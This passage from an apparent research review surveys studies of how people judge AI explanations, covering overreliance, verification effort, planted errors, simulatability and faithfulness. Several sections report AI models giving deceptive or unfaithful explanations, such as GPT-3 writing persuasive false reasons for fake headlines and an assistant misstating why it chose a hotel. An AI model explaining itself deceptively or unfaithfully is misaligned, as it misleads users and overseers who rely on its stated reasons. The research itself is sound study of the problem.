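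People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. In the hiring experiment, three reasons were no more persuasive than one, but the two results may be compatible. Steyvers and colleagues measured how confident people were that an answer was right, while Chen and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI, and longer text may raise confidence without changing many decisions. Participants in the hiring experiment also understood the task well enough to form their own view, whereas few people in the multiple-choice experiments had expert knowledge of the subject.

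Changing the wording was more useful when it gave users information about whether the answer was likely to be right. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users don't normally see. For these questions, that probability gave some indication of whether the answer was right. When the explanations opened with language that matched the probability, such as an expression of doubt when it was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates of the answers' accuracy moved closer to the real accuracy.

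People respond to expressions of certainty or doubt even when these don't indicate whether the reasoning is sound, as in the fact-checking experiment by Sun and colleagues. Such language can improve people's judgement only if the assistant sounds less certain when it is more likely to be wrong.

### The cost of checking

A person who receives an AI answer can accept it unchecked, use the explanation to check it, or solve the problem alone. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose among these options by weighing effort against reward. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it carefully.

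One study used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time and explained each suggestion by highlighting a path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In small and medium-sized mazes, people accepted just as many wrong suggestions with the path as without it. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the path. These mazes were hard to solve but still fairly easy to check.

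Writing the same path out as directions, such as "left, up, right", did not reduce overreliance. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted line, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. This is good evidence that effort itself matters. In a small follow-up, the highlighted path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

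People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, catching all its mistakes is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate, but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one. At the lower rate, accepting everything is a reasonable way to save effort. Some overreliance in experiments may therefore be due to low stakes as well as poor judgement.

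Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of certain hard problems in computer science. For example, finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two linked points match may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a solution by looking at each link in turn.

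One paper's standard for success is complementary performance, which means a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. The paper classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people had also achieved it with just the AI's answer and a confidence score.

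This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They also acknowledge that verification is a matter of degree. Some explanations can confirm an answer but not refute it. For example, a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.

They conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. If a highlighted path leads to the exit without crossing a wall, it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit that way. Faithfulness would matter more to someone trying to fix the AI or predict its mistakes on other mazes. It could also help with individual decisions when a reader can recognise bad reasoning but can't check the answer directly, as in the hotel example.

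The effort required for checking helps explain several of the other results. The contradiction about Brazil was easy to catch because anyone can see that 213 million is about half of 430 million. Opening a source takes more effort, and most people in that experiment never did. An expression of doubt takes no effort to use, but the reader has to rely on the assistant to express it at the right times.

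It doesn't explain why people accept more wrong answers when they see an explanation they can't check. If they ignored the explanation, they would accept as many wrong answers as they do without one. That happened with the written directions in the maze experiment, but in the general-knowledge experiment people accepted more wrong answers when they saw explanatory paragraphs. A fluent paragraph of facts and figures sounds as if it was written by someone who knows the answer, and a list of directions doesn't give that impression.

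## Experiments with flawed or deliberately false explanations

When researchers plant errors in an AI's explanation and ask people whether they see one, people report most contradictions and invented details but miss most omissions. Flawed explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. These experiments are only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because the researchers changed whether explanations were correct, complete or honest, and seldom whether they matched how the AI reached its answer.

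### A flawed explanation can be faithful

Suppose the hotel assistant misreads a rating of 3.9 as 4.9 and recommends the hotel because of the higher number. Its explanation, "I chose it for its 4.9 rating", is incorrect but faithful, because the misread rating is the real cause. If a researcher corrected the number to 3.9, the explanation would give the hotel's true rating but misstate why the assistant recommended it.

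To isolate the effect of faithfulness, researchers would need two equally plausible and equally correct explanations of the same answer, only one of which named the answer's real cause. They would also need to know that cause, which is possible when they supply it themselves, as in tests that add a professor's hint.

Six experiments come close to doing this, but none does. Two planted errors in sound reasoning, one had a model argue for false verdicts, one attributed invented reasons to a nonexistent AI, and two paired right answers with poor explanations. The fake explanations that Sharma and colleagues requested and the flawed rationales that Sun and colleagues used have the same limitation.

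### Which errors people notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied whether explanations were complete, consistent and true to the facts. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a step-by-step explanation, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with clean explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4V. They created omissions by deleting a sentence that mattered to the verdict and smoothing over the gap, contradictions by rewriting a sentence to negate its original claim, and invented details by adding something that was in neither the picture nor the description.

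Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, both on seven-point scales.

| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
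| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Contradictions and invented details lowered agreement by about 0.7 to 0.8 points and trust by about one point, while omissions lowered agreement by 0.2 points and trust by 0.4. People reported errors in 15.5% of the error-free explanations. Omissions raised that rate by 24 percentage points, less than half as much as either of the other errors. Participants also knew from the question that there might be an error. People get no such prompt in ordinary use, so they probably notice fewer errors.

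People who missed a planted error rated their agreement and trust almost as highly as people who saw an explanation without one. Of the people who were shown an explanation with an omission, 27.5% missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the rate for contradictions (14.5%) and invented details (13.0%).

The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in some explanations and "definitely" in others. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes people scrutinize explanations less. But the three rates average 46%, well below the 58% average for flawed explanations alone, so they must include explanations without flaws. Part of the drop could therefore come from people reporting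 fewer errors that weren't there. A confident tone may make people less willing to report errors, whether or not the explanation contains any.

Layout may matter as well. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, then inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into some solutions. Their 50 participants, recruited in university classes, saw the same problem in all six formats. For each solution, they picked the faulty step or said there was no error. Reporting an error in a correct solution counted as a false alarm.

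| Format | Overall favourite | False alarms | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

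Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that are worse for checking. The most popular format did expose errors poorly, but it got only two more votes (13 to 11) than plain step-by-step reasoning, which did best on both measures. People's views about checking were also roughly right. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating an error, and they located errors well with it, although they also saw the most errors that weren't there with it.

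Each false-alarm rate is based on fewer than 50 judgements, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to a handful of people. Each format also needed its own prompt, so the solutions differed in length and wording as well as structure. And participants could compare a flawed solution with correct ones to the same problem, which someone reading a single response can't do. The study is a good reason not to choose a format by popularity alone, but it is weak evidence for any particular format.

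### What an omission hides

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. AI models also have more difficulty with omissions. When Park and colleagues gave their flawed explanations to six models that can interpret pictures, the models caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions.

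The instructions made a large difference. A general request to look for errors caught 31% of the omissions, while a prompt that described the types of error caught 79% without causing more false alarms. A prompt specifically about missing steps caught 90% but produced false alarms on half of the clean explanations. Readers might also benefit from a list of errors to look for, though the researchers didn't test this on people.

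Omissions were also the most common error in explanations that the six models wrote themselves. However, GPT-5.2 counted the errors, and the number of omissions a model counts must depend on how the researchers prompt it.

People often leave obvious premises out of ordinary arguments, so a missing step is not always a fault. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing sentence too obvious to mention.

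Of these errors, omissions matter most for faithfulness, because unfaithful explanations often leave out the real cause, as in the tests with the professor's hint. Such an omission is probably harder to notice than the ones Park and colleagues created. Their deleted sentence left a gap in the argument, and readers could use the picture and the description to see what was missing. The hotel assistant's choice was decided by list order, but its explanation praised the reviews and had no such gap. The 39.4% detection rate is therefore likely higher than the rate at which people would notice that an explanation left out the real cause.

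### Do false reasons persuade?

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 American participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's feedback on each, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only a verdict of true or false, and the other also saw a reason for it. The verdict and the reason were either both honest or both deceptive. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

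GPT-3, now a very old model, wrote the reasons by completing "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, was planning an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with stops in cities including Raleigh. Details like these make a claim sound as if a journalist had investigated it.

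A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32, so the verdict accounted for more than two-thirds of the combined effect. Deceptive verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and adding deceptive explanations lowered it further.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. They suggest this is because falsehoods are more novel and emotional. A simpler possibility is that people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, which left deceptive feedback more room to change them, whatever the quality of the reasons. For example, a person who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The researchers had not planned this comparison of deceptive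 and honest explanations, so it deserves less weight than the comparison between verdicts with and without reasons.

Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. When deceptive explanations of false headlines were invalid, belief ratings were about 0.35 points lower than when they were valid. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines. The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, which could help, but a valid argument can still start from invented facts.

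People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. However, participants seem to have rated their knowledge after they saw the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed. Higher scores on a test of reflective thinking did not detectably protect people from deceptive explanations.

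An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also had about 600 people judge trivia. One of its examples wrongly labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it, as deceptive. The mistake doesn't affect the 2025 results, which cover only headlines, but it shows how easily researchers can mislabel an explanation.

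Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, came closest to varying faithfulness by using what they call bogus explanations, which had no connection to how the AI's suggestions were produced. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw suggestions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. The suggestions actually came from a program that was right half the time and often disagreed with the participant. Half of the participants also saw reasons written by ChatGPT, each based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

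The bogus reasons had no clear effect on agreement. In both groups, people switched to the AI's answer in an average of 8% of disagreements. Seven of the 40 people who saw reasons switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group that saw reasons started with better answers (70% right, against 63%), so they had less to gain by switching. They reported slightly more trust in the AI, but only 31 people from the two groups completed the trust questionnaire.

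Participants didn't notice that the reasons were bogus. Of the 23 who commented on plausibility, only two called the reasons implausible. Nobody remarked that some reasons mentioned the singer's delivery, even though the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. So people can find unfaithful reasons plausible without acting on them. Since no group saw faithful reasons, the experiment can't show whether those would have worked any better.

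### When poor explanations spoil good advice

A bad explanation can make people less likely to accept a right answer. The experiment on moral verdicts provides some of the best evidence for this, because each scenario appeared with both a right and a wrong verdict. A verdict counted as right if it matched the consensus of the people who labelled the scenarios.

| Explanation | Error reported, right verdict | Error reported, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
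|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Planted errors lowered agreement with right verdicts by 0.7 to 1.2 points. They lowered agreement with wrong verdicts by at most half a point, and agreement was slightly higher with omissions than with clean explanations. People already disagreed with most of the wrong verdicts, so a flawed explanation could lower their agreement only a little further.

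Park and colleagues suggest that people examine reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. These figures give that idea little support. When the verdict was wrong, people reported more of the real contradictions (82% against 55%), but they also reported more errors in clean explanations (27% against 4%). Adding a contradiction raised the rate of reports by 55 points when the verdict was wrong and 51 points when it was right. People seem to have been more willing to report an error when they disagreed with the verdict, but hardly better at noticing a real one. Some of their reports about clean explanations may have been correct, since an argument for a wrong conclusion usually has something wrong with it.

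In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) varied the correctness of the advice and the explanation separately. For each of 12 photographed birds, their 136 participants named the species, saw an AI's answer and explanation, and answered again. The AI named six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and in each set of six, three explanations were correct and three incorrect. One group saw written descriptions as explanations, which were incorrect if they didn't fit the species the AI had named. The other group saw three photographs of similar birds, and this explanation was incorrect if at least two of them showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

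Incorrect photographs led people to reject good advice. When less skilled participants had first named the wrong bird and the AI was right, incorrect photographs made them 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer. Incorrect descriptions made a difference of only 3 points. With the AI's help, these participants identified about 49% of birds when the explanation was correct, whatever its form. When the explanation was incorrect, they identified 43% if they read descriptions and 37% if they saw photographs.

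Photographs that correctly showed the species the AI named also misled people when the AI was wrong. Skilled participants who had first named the right bird kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect but only 29% of the time if they were correct. Three pictures that all matched the AI's wrong answer made it look well supported, whereas a mixed set gave people reason to doubt it. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three "incorrect" photographs showed Tennessee warblers, the right species.

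Incorrect photographs could also have been faithful explanations. If they were the ones the system rated most similar, a mix of species might have accurately reflected the system's uncertainty. Spitzer and colleagues classed explanations by whether they fitted the AI's answer, so their results can't separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of that fit.

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues paired right answers with irrelevant reasons. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with help from a simulated chatbot that answered 13 correctly. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but said the other words were colours when they were names of flowers.

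When the chatbot was right, students solved significantly fewer puzzles if its reason was irrelevant than if it was good. The effect was larger among weaker students. The study was small and used different puzzles for the good and irrelevant reasons, although the researchers say the puzzles with irrelevant reasons were, if anything, easier. They also put nine right answers at the start to build trust, so puzzle order could have affected the results.

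Students were about equally confident in their final answers with both kinds of reason. Cabitza and colleagues take this as a sign that the students didn't realise the reasons were misleading. But students may instead have noticed the flaw in a reason, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and confidently chosen a different answer.

That conclusion would have been reasonable, because the chatbot's answer was always right when it gave a good reason but right only half the time when it gave a misleading one. A student who couldn't solve a puzzle therefore had good grounds to doubt an answer with a strange explanation.

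### Why the results differ

The effect of a flawed explanation depends largely on whether people can see the flaw. Anyone can see that three photographs show different birds, and many people notice when an explanation contradicts itself. In experiments with these flaws, people became less willing to accept the answer. Written errors about details such as a warbler's plumage are harder to spot and had much less effect. The false details about the bus tour looked like evidence to anyone who didn't already know that the headline was false, and they made the verdict more convincing.

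A visible flaw in an explanation helps people judge the answer only if flawed explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. Park and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues deliberately removed this link by attaching flawed explanations equally often to right and wrong answers. They had to do this to measure the explanation's effect separately from the answer's correctness, but it also meant that people who distrusted flawed explanations gained nothing overall. If an assistant's explanations are flawed more often when its answers are wrong, the same distrust would protect its users. These experiments may therefore overstate the harm of rejecting badly explained answers.

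Knowing the subject helps people recognise a flawed explanation and gives them an answer of their own to use instead. When the AI was wrong, skilled bird-watchers kept their own answers more often than less skilled participants, whatever the explanation. Knowledge did not help in the headline experiment, but participants there rated their own knowledge, whereas Spitzer and colleagues tested it.

People need AI more when the task is harder. In a related study by Cabitza and colleagues, people working without AI got slightly more than half of the answers wrong, so those with a chatbot had good reason to consider its advice. The Eurovision participants did fairly well without help, had already committed to an answer, and may have trusted what they heard over an AI that was given only the lyrics. Because so few of them were willing to switch answers, even a persuasive explanation would have had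 little visible effect.

The studies also measured different things. Danry and colleagues recorded movements on a sliding scale, which can detect a shift of a third of a point. The Eurovision experiment counted only switches between two options, so a bogus explanation could have made many participants a little less sure of their choice without affecting the results.

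## Tests of whether explanations help people predict the model

A reader who understands how a model reaches its answers should be able to predict how it will answer when the question changes. Explanations have helped AI models make such predictions. In a 2026 study of people, explanations raised prediction accuracy by only 2 percentage points, although participants became much more confident. In another experiment, people did little better than chance at identifying which sentence of a reasoning trace had influenced a later one.

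### The sandwich and the pork belly

Simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's behaviour. To test it, researchers show a reader a question, the model's answer and its explanation. They then change the question, ask the reader to predict the model's new answer, and compare the prediction with the model's actual answer. If readers predict better with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains useful information.

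*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich made with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 says yes, and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork. A second question is whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A reader who believes the explanation would predict another yes, but GPT-4 says no.

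The explanation is plausible and factually correct, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers questions about pork in Morocco. The reader can discover this only by asking the second question, not by rereading the explanation.

### Plausible explanations were no better for prediction

Chen and colleagues were the first to use the test on free-form explanations by language models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes/no questions that require several facts, and choose the better of two replies to an online post. AI models then wrote follow-up questions for each explanation, ten for a yes/no question and six for a pair of replies.

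For the yes/no questions, three people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each follow-up. This was not always obvious. In one case, the explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some people thought this implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it left out the lifespans of turtles and sharks. The researchers dropped the follow-ups whose answers the explanation did not imply, which left about 59%.

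Precision is the share of the remaining follow-ups on which the model gave the answer people had inferred. It averaged 80% for the yes/no questions. For the pairs of replies, GPT-4 made the predictions in place of people, and precision averaged 89%. Guessing would give about 50% in both tasks. But nobody made predictions without the explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. A reader might have predicted many of the model's follow-up answers from the original question and answer alone.

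Other people rated how plausible each explanation was, based on whether its facts were right and its logic was coherent. This definition includes some of what this report calls correctness. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so the ratings were not just noise.

Each precision score for a yes/no question was based on only about six follow-ups. The resulting noise must have weakened the measured correlation with plausibility, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong one. If plausibility and predictive value are unrelated, training a model to write explanations that people like won't make those explanations more useful for predicting its behaviour.

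### Small gains for people

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often. The students saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and guessed again.

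Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Nobody guessed twice without seeing an explanation, so a second look at the question may also have contributed to both increases.

The type of follow-up mattered far more than the explanation:

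| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a similar one | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Supposes that the facts were different | 36% | 40% |

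In the full set of questions, the models' answers changed for 35% to 40% of the follow-ups in the top three rows and for about half of those in the other rows. People often assumed that the model would repeat its first answer, which is a better guess when the model changes its answer less often.

Explanations were least useful for predicting the answer to a follow-up question when they did not cover what that question changed. For example, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Its reasons were that Oscars have a different shape and weight, and that they are awards for acting rather than things to knock down. In the follow-up question, the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes the first reason but not the second, so readers can't tell from the explanation how GPT-4 would answer.

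Some explanations made predictions worse. Hong and Roth give the example of a participant who abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail. The explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

### Larger gains for AI judges

The same study gave the task to two AI judges. Explanations raised the share of correct predictions by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 points for the stronger GPT-4.1. However, much of the gain came from the judges declining to guess less often. The researchers counted each refusal as a wrong prediction, and people did not have the option to refuse.

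GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. With step-by-step explanations, its overall accuracy, which counts refusals to guess as wrong, rose from 66.0% to 80.9%. But it also guessed more often, in 91.9% of cases instead of 76.8%, and its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If it had guessed by coin toss instead of refusing, overall accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, about half the reported gain.

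That is still a real improvement, and a larger one than people achieved. But the AI judges are doubtful substitutes for people. Their yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when random guesses would match half the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but in that task the judges only had to say what an explanation implied.

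*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the other positive study from early 2026, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Five AI models, rather than people, then predicted the 18 models' answers to 7,000 follow-up questions, with and without the explanations. Most of the follow-up questions described another real person in the same dataset who differed from the first in only one or two details.

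Explanations from all 18 models helped, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers also calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible improvement. This share, called the normalised gain, ranged from 11% to 37% across the models.

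These are averages, and some explanations failed badly. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. For the ten models with reported figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations were followed by wrong answers from all five predictors. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", although some of the predictors might have been wrong without them too. On the moral dilemmas, explanations from six of the smaller models made predictions worse on average.

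### Information about the model or about the subject

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, such as Claude's in place of GPT-5's. The substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the original improvement in predictions, so most of the useful information was about the subject of the question or about how language models in general tend to answer.

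The remainder is small but consistent, and it can determine whether a given prediction is right. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short tenure, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. The follow-up described someone with more education and longer tenure. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer after reading its own explanation, and all five were wrong after reading Claude's.

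The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a different test and found no sign of such knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data for both. Each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other model as to itself. The two findings don't directly conflict, because one concerns explanations that models write without special training and the other concerns yes/no predictions after training.

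Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write explanations of their own unexpected behaviour. These explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Stronger predictors also gained less in the other studies. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the two most accurate predictors gained about 5 points and the other three gained 11 or 12. A strong predictor already gets most of the model's answers right, so explanations have less room to improve its accuracy. That can't explain the small gain among people, who were wrong almost 40% of the time without explanations.

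### Whether reasons that come first predict better

Chen and colleagues expected explanation-first responses to be better for prediction, because the model's answer can depend on reasons that come before it. They found no clear difference. Hong and Roth also found no clear difference in their first study, but in a later one, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanation-first responses were far more useful for prediction. The later study used questions about short Wikipedia passages and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5 mini made the predictions.

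| Test | Measure | Explanation-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: GPT-4, yes/no questions, human predictors | Correct predictions | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Chen and colleagues: GPT-3.5, yes/no questions, human predictors | Correct predictions | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Hong and Roth: yes/no questions, GPT-4.1 as predictor | Gain from explanation | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |
| Hong and Roth: Llama 3, questions on passages | Gain from explanation | 24.0 points | 3.2 points |
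| Hong and Roth: Qwen 2.5, questions on passages | Gain from explanation | 22.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Hong and Roth: Mistral, questions on passages | Gain from explanation | 18.4 points | 2.8 points |

Much of the large difference probably comes from what the explanations contained. The researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in one condition and a concise justification in the other, so the reasoning could include more facts that were also relevant to the follow-up question. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning already included the statement that the passage did not mention such an office.

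Llama 3's reasoning also raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy in predicting the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the reasoning's benefit was therefore not specific to Llama 3.

Longer explanations are not always more useful for predicting a model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users were better for prediction than the models' own reasoning traces, which were five times as long. The important factors may have been hard to pick out from the many unimportant ones in the traces. Together, these studies give no good reason to think that putting the reasons first makes a response more useful for predicting the model.

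### Which sentence influenced which

A reader can predict a model's answer without knowing how the model used its reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people have this knowledge by asking them which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace had influenced a later one.

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B, which had each solved 15 simple maths problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, the researchers deleted the earlier sentences one at a time, each time keeping the rest of the preceding text and having the model write that sentence again. The model always chose its most likely next word, so only the deletion could change the result.

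Another AI model then scored the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less meant the deleted sentence had influenced the later one, and a score of 8 or more meant it had not. The researchers ignored scores in between. They checked 200 of this model's judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a problem and the trace up to a certain sentence, and people had to pick the only one of four earlier sentences that had influenced that sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the sentence would have begun without the influential one.

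Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none of them got half of the questions right. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is below the guessing rate.

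One of the questions helps to explain why. The problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not the more obvious earlier sentence in which the model restates the problem, including the 60 metres. When the researchers deleted the "step by step" remark, the model started planning what to work out instead. After they deleted the restatement, the model could still read the distance in the problem.

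A person who chose the restatement understood the argument and was wrong only about what would change the model's next sentence. That is a narrower question than what the final answer depended on. Levy and colleagues did not test whether the deletions changed the final answer, and on such easy problems they often might not. The experiment shows that the logical links a reader sees in a reasoning trace are a poor guide to how the model used the text, but it doesn't show that traces are useless to readers.

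### Rating faithfulness directly

Some researchers have asked people directly how faithful an explanation is. In a master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), eight people judged 100 decisions about whether a text was hate speech. They saw each decision in four versions, one with only the label and three with explanations by a GPT model, and rated each version for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness.

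The correlations between rated and measured faithfulness were all below 0.03. People also trusted wrong decisions almost as much as right ones, giving them trust ratings 96% to 98% as high.

The study had only eight participants, so we can infer little about people in general from its 9,600 ratings. The measure of faithfulness is a bigger problem, because Aziz compared the explanations with words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for calling a text hateful. Those words show how people justify the label, not how a model chose it. The GPT model was also explaining the decisions of a separate program, and it received information about which words had affected them in only one version. The thesis therefore shows that these eight people's ratings did not track how well the explanations agreed with the annotators, a measure closer to correctness than to faithfulness.

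None of these studies asked people to judge explanations whose faithfulness researchers had established by experiment, as in the hint tests. A study that did so would be a better test.

Researchers themselves sometimes rely on readers' judgements of faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has annotators read a question, a model's reasoning and its answer, then label the reasoning as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. The instructions list gaps, contradictions and missing steps as signs of unfaithfulness. But a faithful account of muddled reasoning would also contain these, and an unfaithful explanation can lack them, as the hotel assistant's false claim about reviews would. The trace experiment's results are another reason to doubt labels based on reading alone.

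### Whether prediction is a sufficient test

The positive and negative findings are compatible, because a reader can predict an answer without knowing how the model produced it. Suppose a model's explanation of an answer includes the fact that Portuguese is the official language of Brazil. A reader can then predict that the model will answer yes when asked whether Brazilian newsreaders speak Portuguese. The prediction will probably be right even if the model didn't use that fact to produce its first answer, because nearly any model that has learned the fact will answer yes. The reader may have no way to tell whether the explanation was faithful.

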